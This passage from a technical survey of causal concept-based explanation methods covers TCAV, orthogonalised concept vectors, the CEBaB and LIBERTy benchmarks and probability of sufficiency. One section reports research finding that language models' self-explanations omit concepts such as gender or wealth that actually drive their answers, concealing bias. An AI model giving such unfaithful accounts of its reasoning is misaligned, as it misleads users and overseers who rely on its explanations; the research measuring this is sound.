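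They also calculated TCAV scores for the birds. Each class had one defining part, such as a particular wing, and the other parts were random, so the network had to use the defining part. That part's score should therefore be far from 0.5. Pattern-based vectors gave the most extreme possible scores in all three networks tested, while the classifier vectors did so in only one.

Pattern-based vectors are worse at detecting whether a concept is present. A more serious limitation is that they keep whatever else the concept images have in common, which is why "red" tilted towards "horizontal" in the two-activation network. The bird experiment could not reveal this weakness because the other parts were random.

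Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues explain the weakness with the example of a background feature that appears in 99 of 100 concept images. The one exception barely changes the average, but a classifier can learn from it that the feature is unnecessary. In their tests on random backgrounds, pattern-based vectors were slightly less accurate than ordinary ones (53.5% against 55.1%), and their accuracy did not improve with more examples. The vectors for different concepts were also more alike, with an average similarity of 0.21 against 0.09. Pattern-based vectors therefore handle noise well but can make confounding worse.

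### Making vectors orthogonal

Two vectors are orthogonal if they are at right angles, which means that their cosine similarity is zero and a step along one is no step along the other. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, use this property to separate concepts that occur together. In the CelebA photographs, beards and neckties both appear mainly on men, so their vectors point in similar directions. The method leaves the network alone and adjusts all the concept vectors together by minimising

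L = L_CAV + α · L_orth

The first term is the error of the pattern-based regression, which keeps each vector close to its concept. The second term, weighted by α, grows with the squared cosine similarities between different vectors. If α is very large, the vectors become orthogonal but no longer detect their concepts. With α between 0.0001 and 1, the vectors became orthogonal and detected their concepts slightly better on average.

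Some attributes got worse, though, despite the average improvement. Of the 40 face attributes in CelebA, "pale skin" improved the most and "young" declined the most. Perhaps "young" declined because youth shows in many of the other attributes, such as hair and skin, so removing the overlap also removed part of the concept.

Erogullari and colleagues tested the necktie vector in a network that generates faces. Moving a face along the original vector added a necktie, but also a moustache and eyeglasses. The orthogonal vector added the tie with much less change to the rest of the face. The evidence is a few example pictures.

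A second test measured the benefit. The researchers put a timestamp on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, and trained a network to recognise blond hair. They also put a white box in half of the photographs with a timestamp and in 10% of those without one. As intended, the network learned the timestamp as a shortcut. They then tried to remove the shortcut by subtracting the timestamp direction from the activations.

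The original vector improved accuracy slightly on photographs with timestamps but reduced it considerably on clean ones. The orthogonal vector gave good accuracy on both. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, because it comes from changing the activations and observing the output. But a timestamp and a white box are unrelated marks that the network probably doesn't represent with the same features, so they are an easier case than beards and moustaches.

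### When two concepts share features

Whether making the vectors orthogonal helps depends on why they overlap. In the two-activation network with the 60/40 bars, the mean-difference vectors are (0.20, 0.98) for "red" and (0.98, 0.20) for "horizontal", with a cosine similarity of 0.38. Turning them away from each other by equal angles until they are orthogonal gives (0, 1) and (1, 0), which removes the false derivative of 0.20 for "red". This works because the network represents colour and orientation separately, so the overlap came only from the examples.

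Suppose a network has three activations: one for facial hair in general, one for hair on the chin and one for hair on the upper lip. A beard raises the first and second, and a moustache raises the first and third. The correct vectors are (0.71, 0.71, 0) for "beard" and (0.71, 0, 0.71) for "moustache". Their similarity is 0.5, because the concepts share a feature.

Rotating these two vectors until they are orthogonal changes "beard" to (0.58, 0.79, −0.21). If a class score equals the upper-lip activation, a beard has no effect on it, and the original vector correctly gives a derivative of 0. The orthogonal vector gives −0.21 for every image, a false positive that makes "beard" seem to count against the class. The analyst could not have foreseen this from the similarities alone, since 0.38 and 0.5 are close.

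Such overlap also occurs in language. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of sentiment and toxicity, which may be inseparable to some degree because toxic text usually has negative sentiment. Mutually exclusive concepts raise a similar problem. Nicolson and colleagues often found negative similarities between the vectors for different colours, so their "red" vector also meant "not blue" and "not green". An object in Elements has only one colour, so painting a blue object red also removes the blue. A "red" vector orthogonal to "blue" would not capture that removal.

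Correctly separating two concepts' directions in one layer might not keep their effects separate, because later layers can combine the directions again. Mueller and colleagues found that changing two features at once produced almost exactly the sum of their individual effects. The features did not interact, but each still affected unrelated concepts. They caution that methods designed to produce orthogonal features may not recover independent mechanisms.

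Rane and colleagues regard both repairs as treating individual symptoms, and ICON instead divides the credit among the concepts and the label. But dividing the credit statistically does not reveal which features two concepts share either. The true direction that Pahde and colleagues used as their reference would be more informative. An analyst could draw a beard on a face without changing the upper lip, record how the activations change, and compare that change with the "beard" vector. This requires a counterfactual pair for each test image, and with such pairs the analyst could also run the whole model and measure directly how much the beard changes the output.

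## Testing explanation methods against known causal effects

An analyst with counterfactual pairs can also use them to grade explanation methods. Each pair gives a concept's measured effect on one input (its ICaCE). The analyst grades a method by how closely it estimates this effect without seeing the counterfactual. The experiments with bars and pasted objects tested one concept at a time. Later benchmarks use texts in which four to eight concepts vary together, which is closer to what an auditor faces.

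### Error distance and order-faithfulness

A classifier returns one number per class, so both the true effect and the estimate are lists of numbers. Abraham and colleagues compare the two lists in three ways:

- the L2 distance is the straight-line distance between them, which depends on both size and direction;
- the cosine distance is 1 minus their cosine similarity, which depends only on direction;
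- the norm difference is the difference between their lengths, which depends only on size.

Toker and colleagues average the three and call the result the error distance. A perfect method scores 0.

Some methods return scores on their own scale, so comparing those scores directly with the causal effect is unfair. Gat and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker requirement called order-faithfulness, under which an explanation should rank one concept change above another only if the first has the larger causal effect. Toker and colleagues measure this by taking pairs of concept changes and counting how often, for each class, the difference between the true effects has the same sign as the difference between the estimated effects. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing would score about 0.5.

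A hypothetical classifier of restaurant reviews shows how the two measures can disagree. It gives a review 0.9 for "positive" and 0.1 for "negative". Making the food bad lowers the positive score by 0.60, and making the room noisy lowers it by 0.10. The negative score rises by the same amounts. Method A estimates both effects at a tenth of their true size, which keeps their proportions correct. Method B is confounded because noisy restaurants in its audit dataset often serve bad food, so it attributes the effect of bad food to noise.

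| | Effect of bad food | Effect of noise | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | −0.60 | −0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| Method A | −0.06 | −0.01 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Method B | −0.40 | −0.45 | 0.26 | 0 |

Both methods get the direction right, so every cosine distance is 0. For method A and bad food, the L2 distance and the norm difference are both 0.54 × √2 ≈ 0.76, so the average of the three distances is 0.51. The same calculation for noise gives 0.08, and the mean across the two concepts is 0.30. Method B has the smaller error but ranks noise above food. Method A is the better choice for an analyst who only wants to know which concept matters more.

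### Judging scores by how often a concept occurs

An older standard needs no counterfactual pairs. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) judged global scores by how closely they follow a concept's frequency in a class. By this standard, if 90% of the birds of one species have black wings, "black wings" should score high for that species.

Crabbé and van der Schaar's own method replaces the concept vector with a region of activation space where examples of the concept cluster. Its score, TCAR, is the share of a class's examples whose activations fall inside that region. Across all pairs of class and concept, TCAR's correlation with the true frequencies was 1.00 for handwritten digits, 0.99 for heartbeat recordings and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV. They conclude that TCAR reflects the association between classes and concepts more faithfully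 than TCAV.

The association between a class and a concept exists in the data whether or not the model uses it. The TCAR calculation doesn't involve the upper part of the network, so if a network encodes a concept but doesn't use it, TCAR will still be close to the concept's frequency.

A badly confounded score can also get full marks on this standard. Suppose the colour-blind bar classifier sees bars that may be red, striped or framed, and ignores all three properties:

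| Concept | Share of horizontal / vertical bars | Conditional difference | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 60% / 40% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Striped | 75% / 25% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Framed | 90% / 10% | 0.80 | 0 |

The conditional difference rises linearly with the concept's frequency among horizontal bars, so their correlation is exactly 1. Judged by causal effects, all three scores are false positives, and the most frequent concept has the largest error.

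Crabbé and van der Schaar chose concepts that clearly belong to particular classes, such as a loop in certain digits, and expected the networks to rely on them. If the networks did, how often a concept appears in a class would be a reasonable proxy for its importance, but whether a network relies on a concept is what an auditor is trying to find out. Some of TCAV's scores do look wrong, such as the association it found between American crows and yellow wings. Checking this would require editing images of crows to give them yellow wings and measuring how the network's score for the crow class changes.

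### Restaurant reviews edited by people

CEBaB, which Abraham and colleagues released in 2022, was the first large benchmark to provide such changes for natural text. It began with 2,299 reviews from the booking website OpenTable. Crowdworkers edited each one to change what it said about the food, service, ambiance or noise, and kept everything else the same. For example, one reviewer had called the food average and the service terrible. When a worker changed "average" to "above average", the overall rating that other workers gave the review rose from two stars to three.

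The collection grew to 15,089 texts, each rated by five people. In 99% of the edits, a majority of raters agreed that the aspect now had the intended value. The reference effects are still somewhat imprecise. In 176 cases, two edits had the same original and the same goal, and most of these pairs differed by at most one star. A one-star difference is smaller than the average effect of turning bad food into good food, 1.84 stars, but larger than the 0.72-star effect for noise level.

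Abraham and colleagues tested six explanation methods, including the familiar conditional difference (ConExp) and TCAV. S-Learner is the regression on all concept labels described earlier. ConceptSHAP divides credit among concept vectors using Shapley values. INLP repeatedly removes from the activations whatever a linear classifier could use to detect the concept. CausaLM retrains the language model so that it no longer represents the concept but keeps a likely confounder.

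They added a matching baseline called Approx. It looks for another original review with the aspect values that the edited review ought to have, and uses that review's score. These were the errors in explaining a version of BERT that predicts one to five stars:

| Method | L2 distance | Cosine distance | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approx (matching) | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
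| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ConExp | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

No method beat the simple baseline on all three distances, and only S-Learner and INLP beat it on any. When BERT had to predict only "positive" or "negative", the baseline had the lowest L2 distance, at 0.19, and the next lowest was 0.31.

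The comparison between ConExp and S-Learner bears most directly on confounding. Both work from concept labels alone, but S-Learner controls for the other three aspects, and its error was 0.08 or 0.09 lower on every distance. Some of that gain may come from S-Learner's ability to give different estimates for different reviews, whereas ConExp gives every review the same one.

TCAV's result is weaker evidence about confounding than it seems. TCAV normally gives one score for a whole class, so Abraham and colleagues had to adapt it to return the derivative along the concept vector for each review. This derivative is the same whether the analyst asks about making the service good or leaving it out of the review. INLP and CausaLM are similarly limited because they estimate only the effect of removing a concept, which covers two of the six possible changes. Approx and S-Learner, by contrast, received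 both the change to be estimated and predicted labels for every aspect.

### Rewriting with language models takes the lead

In 2023 Gat and colleagues used CEBaB to compare matching with counterfactuals written by language models. They explained five classifiers, three of them fine-tuned on the reviews and two of them general chat models from the Llama 2 family. The figures below are averages over the classifiers, the three distances and 24 concept changes:

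| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Rewriting by a small model fine-tuned on people's edits | 0.28 |
| Rewriting by ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 |
| Rewriting by ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 |
| Matching with an encoder trained on counterfactuals | 0.52 |
| Matching on predicted aspects (Approx) | 0.58 |
| Random review with the new value of the concept | 0.66 |

Averaging over ten rewrites or ten matches reduced every method's error, but rewriting remained much more accurate. Much of matching's error came from the lack of a suitable review to match. When Gat and colleagues added the human-edited counterfactuals to the candidate pool, the error of their trained matching method fell from 0.52 to 0.09.

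They also proved that if approximate counterfactuals give the right output on average, the resulting ranking of concepts is order-faithful for every process that could have generated the data. No method that uses only observed data has this guarantee, because one can add a hidden confounder to any such process that leaves the observed data unchanged but reverses the true order of two effects. The method will give the same answer in both cases. The proof does not establish whether a language model's rewrites give the right output on average.

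CEBaB could not fully answer that question, because its reference counterfactuals are edits too. The most accurate rewriter was trained on pairs of original and edited reviews from the same collection, so it was trained to imitate the crowdworkers' edits. Gat and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second dataset they built, about people's stances on topics such as abortion. GPT-4 wrote the reference counterfactuals for that dataset, which again favoured methods that use a language model to rewrite text.

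### LIBERTy: counterfactuals from a specified process

LIBERTy, which Toker and colleagues published in January 2026, takes its references from a process with known rules. In its three datasets, a model predicts workplace violence from interviews with nurses, an illness (migraine, sinusitis or influenza) from posts on a medical forum, and an applicant's quality from the personal statement in a CV. Each dataset has seven or eight concepts besides the label, and a causal graph with equations for how they influence each other. GPT-4o turns each set of concept values into a text of 300 to 350 words.

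Toker and colleagues make all their counterfactuals the way described earlier for the CVs. In one published pair, they changed a nurse from male to female, which also moved the nurse from the psychiatric ward to intensive care because gender is part of the equation for the department. The reference is therefore gender's total effect.

They explained five models. DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen 2.5 had been through fine-tuning on 1,500 texts per dataset, while Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o worked from instructions alone. The eight explanation methods were rewriting by Gemini 1.5 Pro, five kinds of matching, ConceptSHAP with TCAV's concept vectors, and LEACE, which erases everything about a concept that a linear classifier could read from the activations. Seven of them can explain single texts:

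| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder fine-tuned to predict the label | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on the predicted probabilities of all concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values (Approx) | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, encoder without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting | 0.55 | 0.49 |
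| Erasure (LEACE) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The row for erasure covers only the medical posts and the three fine-tuned models, because erasing a concept makes sense for a symptom but not for a person's age. On those same posts and models, rewriting had an average error of 0.59 and an order-faithfulness of 0.47, so the two methods were closer than they appear in the table.

Ties may partly explain why an order-faithfulness of 0.49 is close to what guessing would give. If a rewrite leaves the model's output unchanged, the estimated difference can be exactly zero, which doesn't match the sign of any real difference. This could be why rewriting scored only 0.10 for Llama 3.1 on the medical posts, far below chance.

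### Global rankings

For global explanations, Toker and colleagues ranked the concepts by the importance score described earlier and checked how many pairs of concepts each method put in the same order as this ranking. The violence data have seven concepts and so 21 pairs. Matching with the fine-tuned encoder ordered 86% of them correctly on average, rewriting 77% and ConceptSHAP 44%. On the medical posts, the figures were 88%, 48% and 33%.

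ConceptSHAP was the only method in this comparison that used concept vectors, and it did worse than guessing on all three datasets. Confounded vectors are one possible cause. Another is that ConceptSHAP measures how much a concept contributes to prediction accuracy, which may differ from how much the output changes when the concept changes.

Even the best method could leave out something an auditor would want to know. The three concepts with the largest effects on GPT-4o's judgments of CVs were work experience, education and race. The fine-tuned encoder's top three were education, work experience and age, while the top three from rewriting were work experience, education and socioeconomic status. Neither list would have given the auditor a reason to look into race.

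### Why rewriting lost its lead

The error for rewriting rose from about 0.3 on CEBaB to 0.55 on LIBERTy, while the error for the best matching method fell from 0.52 to 0.34. Toker and colleagues attribute this reversal to where the references come from. People and language models both change as little as possible when they edit a review, so CEBaB partly measures how well a model imitates human editing. In LIBERTy, the right answer depends on the data-generating rules, which the rewriting model has never seen.

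Lack of information about how changes spread is a plausible reason for rewriting's errors on the CVs and the nurses, where changing one concept often changes others. But it can't be the main reason overall, because rewriting had its largest error on the medical data, 0.67 compared with 0.47 for the nurses. In the medical data, only light sensitivity and nasal congestion influence another symptom (headache). For the other five symptoms, the correct counterfactual changes only that symptom, so a minimal edit should do well.

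The wording of the texts may matter more. In a published pair of medical posts, as in the earlier pair of CVs, GPT-4o added a detail unrelated to the changed concept. A rewriter that edits the original would not add such details. It might also describe mild dizziness differently from GPT-4o, whose prose the fine-tuned models were trained on. Matching avoids both the unfamiliar wording and the need to know the rules, because its candidates come from the same process as the references. An auditor whose documents were written by many people would not have that advantage.

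The prompt results support the same conclusion, since naming the mediators did not give the lowest error. The "Fix All" prompt did, and despite its name it allows linked concepts to change where consistency requires it. A newer model than Gemini 1.5 Pro would probably write better counterfactuals.

### Responses to race, gender and age

The same pairs show how strongly each model responds to a concept. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the class probabilities and average the totals over texts. They compare the results with the concept's effect on the true label under the dataset's rules:

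| Concept | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 (fine-tuned) | Effect on true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVs: gender | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| CVs: race | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| CVs: education | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 1.36 |
| Nurses: gender | 0.59 | 0.23 | 1.31 | 1.27 |
| Nurses: race | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Nurses: department | 1.20 | 0.23 | 1.31 | 1.23 |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 mostly responded less to demographic concepts than the fine-tuned models did. Toker and colleagues believe that this reflects deliberate training against bias.

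The figures only partly support that. Llama 3.1 responded weakly, and about equally, to all seven concepts in the nurse interviews, including the department, which suggests that it made little use of the interviews. GPT-4o responded to a nurse's race more strongly than the dataset's rules would justify. Neither model had learned those rules, so there was no reason to expect their responses to match the last column.

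These are also total effects. In the nurse data, race influences the department, and GPT-4o responds strongly to the department. Its response to race could therefore come entirely from the resulting change in department.

### Objections to the benchmark

Because GPT-4o wrote all the texts, their quality is open to question. Toker and colleagues asked 13 graduates to check a sample. The graduates gave the texts 4.85 out of 5 for fluency, and gave the counterfactuals 4.44 for plausibility as the same person's text in a parallel world. They found 94% of the concept values in the texts, but only 85% in the CVs. A missing value weakens the test, since a model can hardly respond to a certificate that the CV does not mention.

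Another objection is that the causal graphs are simplified or invented. The graph for the nurses comes from a study of violence against nurses in Minnesota, while the other two draw more loosely on medical sources and labour statistics. Toker and colleagues reply that an explanation is faithful to a model, not to the world. A model's output differs by a certain amount between two texts, however unrealistic they are, and a good method should recover that amount even if the model relies on a spurious correlation.

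That reply is right about the measurement but does not address how the second text is chosen. The graph determines which other concepts change along with gender. In the earlier example of a woman's CV, the same screening model's score rose by 0.25 if her degree changed with her gender and by 0.05 if it did not. A rewriter that changed only the gender would give the correct direct effect, yet LIBERTy would record an error of 0.20. A different graph could therefore change the ranking of methods even if every model stayed the same.

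The winning method also had an advantage with one of the explained models, a DeBERTa network fine-tuned to predict the label, because the method's encoder was a DeBERTa network fine-tuned for the same task. The method's error was 0.16 for that model, 0.27 for T5, 0.39 for Qwen 2.5, 0.41 for Llama 3.1 and 0.48 for GPT-4o. Its average error over the other four models was still the lowest, at about 0.39 compared with 0.46 for the next best method.

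For GPT-4o, however, the lead was small, and on the CVs it disappeared. Rewriting had the lowest error there (0.43, against 0.50 for the fine-tuned encoder), and the fine-tuned encoder had the worst global ranking of the six methods tested, with 64% of pairs in the right order. On CEBaB, Gat and colleagues had also found that a sentence encoder fine-tuned to predict the star rating did no better than picking a random review with the new concept value. An auditor should therefore test a method on a model and texts like their own before relying on its place in either benchmark.

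### Testing what language models say about themselves

Language models can also explain their own answers in words, usually by referring to concepts. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations with the same kind of intervention. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials, and its explanations referred to age, skills and character. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of trials. None of the explanations in either version mentioned gender.

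Matton and colleagues calculate two numbers for each concept in a question. The first is the concept's causal effect, which is how much the distribution of a model's answers changes when GPT-4o edits the question to remove the concept or replace its value. They measure this change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the two distributions are the same and larger the more they differ. The second is the share of the model's explanations that imply the concept influenced the answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two numbers across the concepts in a question, so a faithful model's explanations mention a concept more often the more it affects the answers.

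They applied this to 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 50 answers to each version of a question:

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |

GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three models, scored highest on both sets, but the ranking is uncertain because there were so few questions. On the social questions, its 90% interval (0.42 to 1.00) overlaps with GPT-4o's (0.24 to 0.86). All three models are more than two years old, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

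One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which of them is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined, explaining that the men's actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often picked the man who had asked for help, although his actions were just as ambiguous. Wealth had an effect of 0.64, but none of the explanations mentioned it. They all mentioned the men's tasks, which had an effect of 0.03. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model decline to answer when a question mentions social identity.

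In a medical case, a young woman collapses at cheerleading practice and refuses food and treatment. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect (0.32) on Claude's choice of long-term treatment, but Claude's explanations never included it. They always included her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, so a doctor reading them would have checked the wrong evidence.

Explanations can also have a high correlation score and still leave out something important. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake sale question because its answers depended on the men's tasks and its explanations mentioned them. Wealth had almost as large an effect as the tasks (0.28 against 0.37), but only 2% of the explanations mentioned it. Across the social questions, GPT-3.5's explanations also concealed bias more often than those of the other models. Concealing bias may do more harm than concealing a safety measure.

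Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. Suppose a question says that a patient feels feverish and also gives a temperature of 39.5 °C. If the model's diagnosis depends on fever, removing only one of these details may change nothing, because the other still conveys it. Both details would have an effect near zero, and an explanation that correctly cited the fever would count as unfaithful. Matton and colleagues suggest changing several concepts at once, and removing both details together would reveal the effect here.

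## What a causal concept effect leaves out when used alone

A benchmark treats the measured effect of a concept as the correct answer and grades explanation methods against it. An auditor who already has that answer could simply report it. The argument for using causal concept effects mainly to judge other explanations, and not as explanations on their own, has five premises:

1. The effect is an average, so opposite effects on different inputs can cancel out.
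2. It covers only concepts that somebody thought to test.
3. It doesn't show where in the input a concept acts, or which internal steps carry its influence.
4. It holds for one population of inputs and one way of changing the concept.
5. It requires counterfactual pairs, which auditors seldom have for their own data.

Goyal and colleagues take the opposite view and offer the CaCE as an explanation "in and of itself". Toker and colleagues agree that an ideal method would estimate the CaCE for global explanations and the ICaCE for local ones. On this view, a TCAV score is at best an indirect estimate of a number the auditor already has, so reporting it is pointless. The fairest way to test this view's premises is to assume that the auditor knows every effect exactly, which rules out errors from editing or generating inputs.

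### Effects that cancel out

Suppose a ruler in a photograph raises a classifier's melanoma score by 0.4 on pale skin and lowers it by 0.4 on dark skin, and half of the photographs show each skin tone. The average effect is zero, the same as for a classifier that ignores rulers. An auditor who saw only the average would clear the classifier, even though a ruler changes its score by 0.4 in every photograph.

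The counterfactual pairs used to compute the average would still reveal the problem. The mean absolute effect is 0.4, and a histogram of the individual effects would show two clusters even if nobody had suspected that skin tone mattered. This is therefore an objection to reporting only the mean, and an auditor can address it using causal measurements alone.

The result depends on whether one averages the effects before or after taking absolute values. To rank concepts globally, Toker and colleagues average the effects over texts and then add up the absolute values across classes. To measure a model's sensitivity, they take the absolute values for each text first. With two classes, "melanoma" and "harmless", the ruler would score 0 on the first calculation and 0.8 on the second. An explanation method that correctly ranked the ruler first would score worse when judged against the global ranking.

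Absolute values hide the direction of an effect, and outside this idealised case they turn random editing errors into apparent effects. Separate averages for pale and dark skin would be more informative. If the average effect differs from zero, the model must respond to the concept on at least some inputs, but an average of zero does not prove that the model ignores it.

### Untested concepts and internal steps

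Suppose a classifier's melanoma score rises by 0.3 if there is surgical ink on the skin and by 0.5 if there is a ruler. An auditor who tests only ink will correctly find an effect of 0.3 but won't learn that the ruler matters more. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) warn against choosing concepts according to what ought to guide a model, because this could hide unwanted behaviour. In their experiment, they chose the concepts that correlated most with the attribute being predicted. This is a sensible way to look for shortcuts, but it can only find those that somebody has labelled.

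TCAV also starts from a concept that the analyst has chosen, so this limitation is no reason to prefer a TCAV score to a known causal effect. Adding a method that can find concepts nobody listed would help address it.

A concept effect also leaves out how the model works internally. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two models can behave identically while relying on very different internal mechanisms. Because a concept effect depends only on outputs, it would be the same for both models, whatever the concept. This hardly matters to someone deciding whether to use a model on familiar inputs, but it matters a lot to an engineer who has to repair one. An engineer who knows that ink adds 0.3 to the score still doesn't know which layer to change, or whether the network reacts to the purple colour or to the thin lines. The engineer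 could test colour and lines separately, but would need new edited images and a good guess about how to split the concept.

More detailed explanations also have problems, and concept interventions are a useful check on them. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model that turns "the doctor" into the masculine Spanish "el doctor". In its toy training data, all doctors are men and all men are doctors. An analyst finds a neuron that determines the masculine form, but cannot tell from similar data whether it responds to "doctor" or to "male". Only a response to "doctor" would suggest that the model infers gender from profession. To find out, the analyst needs sentences that change the profession while keeping gender fixed, or the reverse.

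An auditor could check an internal explanation of the ink effect in a similar way. If certain units carry the influence of ink, blocking them should remove most of the effect. A fall from 0.30 to 0.05 would support the explanation. If the effect stayed near 0.30, the explanation would be wrong, or at least incomplete. The auditor would need to know the effect to run this test, but could not have identified the units from the effect alone.

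### Other populations and other changes

A pasted-in car and a real one can affect the same classifier differently, so Goyal and colleagues add a subscript to the expectation to indicate the process that generates the images. The effect also depends on the population of inputs.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat applying an effect from one population to another as a question of transportability, a term from causal inference. An effect is transportable if an analyst can justify applying it in a new setting, given how the settings differ. Suppose ink raises the melanoma score by 0.30 on pale skin and 0.05 on dark skin. The average effect is 0.25 in a hospital where 80% of patients have pale skin, but 0.10 in one where only 20% do. An auditor who applied the first hospital's figure to the second would overstate the effect by a factor of 2.5.

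With a separate effect for each skin tone, the auditor can calculate the second hospital's average effect without editing any of its images, provided that skin tone is the only relevant difference between the hospitals. If the second hospital's cameras also made the ink look paler, the effects for both skin tones could change. This isn't a reason to prefer a proxy such as TCAV, because a TCAV score also depends on the images used to compute it.

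### When reporting the effect is enough

The shortage of counterfactual pairs limits how often anyone knows a concept's causal effect, but not what the effect can show once it is known. Toker and colleagues leave counterfactuals out of the data they give to explanation methods because, as they note, such pairs are unavailable in real-world settings.

If pairs of images that differ only in the concept do exist, a proxy such as TCAV is pointless for a yes-or-no question about one named concept. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether surgical ink changes a classifier's scores on one hospital's photographs. If the auditor can add and remove ink without altering the rest of the picture, the change in each photograph's score answers the question. TCAV adds nothing here, since any TCAV score that disagreed with that answer would be wrong.

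An auditor can't use causal concept effects alone to find out which of many unlisted concepts matter, or how to repair the network. The auditor also can't measure these effects for concepts that nobody can edit reliably, which might include a patient's age or the make of a scanner. Those concepts need a method that doesn't require editing, and the auditor can use known effects to choose one. For example, the auditor could measure the effects of ink and rulers by editing images, check whether the other method reproduces those effects, and, if it does, use that method for age.

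This inference has a gap. Age has its own correlations with melanoma and with other concepts, so a method could be right about ink and wrong about age. Joshi and colleagues raise the same problem in reply to a proposal by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and others to judge methods by their success on well-chosen proxy tasks. They argue that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the proxy and fail the real task. The inference is weaker still when the known effects come from a public benchmark, as the reversal between rewriting and matching showed.

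An auditor can narrow the gap by making the test harder. If age correlates strongly with melanoma in the audit dataset, the auditor could select photographs in which ink correlates with melanoma just as strongly, and check whether the method being tested still estimates the effect of ink correctly. This at least tests the method under the kind of confounding that will be present when the auditor uses it to estimate the effect of age.

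The argument for the evaluating role therefore only partly succeeds. Cancelling effects and changing populations are reasons to report causal effects in more detail. Untested concepts, hidden internal steps and missing pairs are reasons to use other methods as well, and to judge them against known effects. None of these is a reason to replace a known effect with a less direct estimate of the same thing.

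### Probability of sufficiency

Some newer work extends the causal measure to supply part of what the average leaves out. Bjøru and colleagues ask how often changing a concept would be enough to change a model's decision. For a concept C and a decision ŷ, each coded as 0 or 1, the probability of sufficiency is

P(ŷ = 1 after do(C = 1) | C = 0, ŷ = 0)

This is the probability that adding the concept would turn the decision from 0 to 1, among inputs that lack the concept and currently get a 0.

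The probability of sufficiency can differ sharply from the average effect. Suppose ink raises every melanoma score by 0.1, and the classifier reports melanoma above 0.5. If all the ink-free lesions score 0.45, adding ink changes every decision to melanoma and the probability is 1. If they all score 0.20, it changes none and the probability is 0. The measure can also detect effects that cancel out in the average. If every lesion scores 0.45 without a ruler, and adding one moves half of them to 0.85 and half to 0.05, the average effect is zero but the probability of sufficiency is 0.5. However, it misses changes that stop short of the threshold, such as a rise from 0.20 to 0.45.

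The method needs three components: the classifier, a causal model of how the concepts influence one another, and a generator that turns changed concepts into images. Bjøru and colleagues tried it on celebrity photographs from CelebA, using StarGAN as the generator. Among people without grey hair whom the classifier labelled young, adding grey hair changed the decision to "old" for 31.8%, while adding glasses to those without them did so for only 0.2%. The overall figure for grey hair does not show that it changed the decision for 58.0% of the men and 18.1% of the women.

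The causal model matters when one concept influences another. In one example, the researchers changed a young woman's age to old, but the classifier still classified her as young unless she also had grey hair or glasses. Under the causal model, she would have either with a probability of 12.1%, so this was the probability that making her old would change the decision. If the concepts were independent, that probability would be zero. It ranged from 12.1% to 13.8% across all the causal models that fitted both the data and the assumed diagram. This range does not account for errors in the diagram, and the researchers concede that some arrows, such as the one from gender to smiling, may not represent real causes.

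A second classifier judged attractiveness, and here the results conflicted with TCAV. For women of all ages whom the classifier considered unattractive, "arched eyebrows" had a TCAV score of 0.995, the highest of the six concepts tested, while the score for removing them was only 0.011. Yet among the young women in this group, adding arched eyebrows changed the decision for only 3.4% of those who lacked them, and removing them changed it for 8.5% of those who had them. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that the concept vector picked up other features that accompany arched eyebrows.

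That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. TCAV counts small increases in the score, however far the score is from the threshold, so a concept can have a high TCAV score but change few decisions. Flaws in the generated images may also have affected the results. Adding a five o'clock shadow turned 13.9% of the young women from unattractive to attractive, which looks more like a side effect of the generator than a response to stubble. The researchers acknowledge that their grey-haired images were poorer, and that the generator can make a borderline person look slightly older or younger whichever concept it changes. Without known effects for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the 31.8% is due to grey hair.

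### Mediation through concepts

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) addresses the internal steps. Its system, CCW-Net, keeps most of a trained network but replaces the final part. A new encoder turns the network's last hidden layer into one vector per concept, whose length indicates whether the concept is present. A second component computes the output from these vectors alone. The concepts are mediators by design, because the input can affect the output only through them.

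Training adds causal requirements to the usual goal of accurate predictions:

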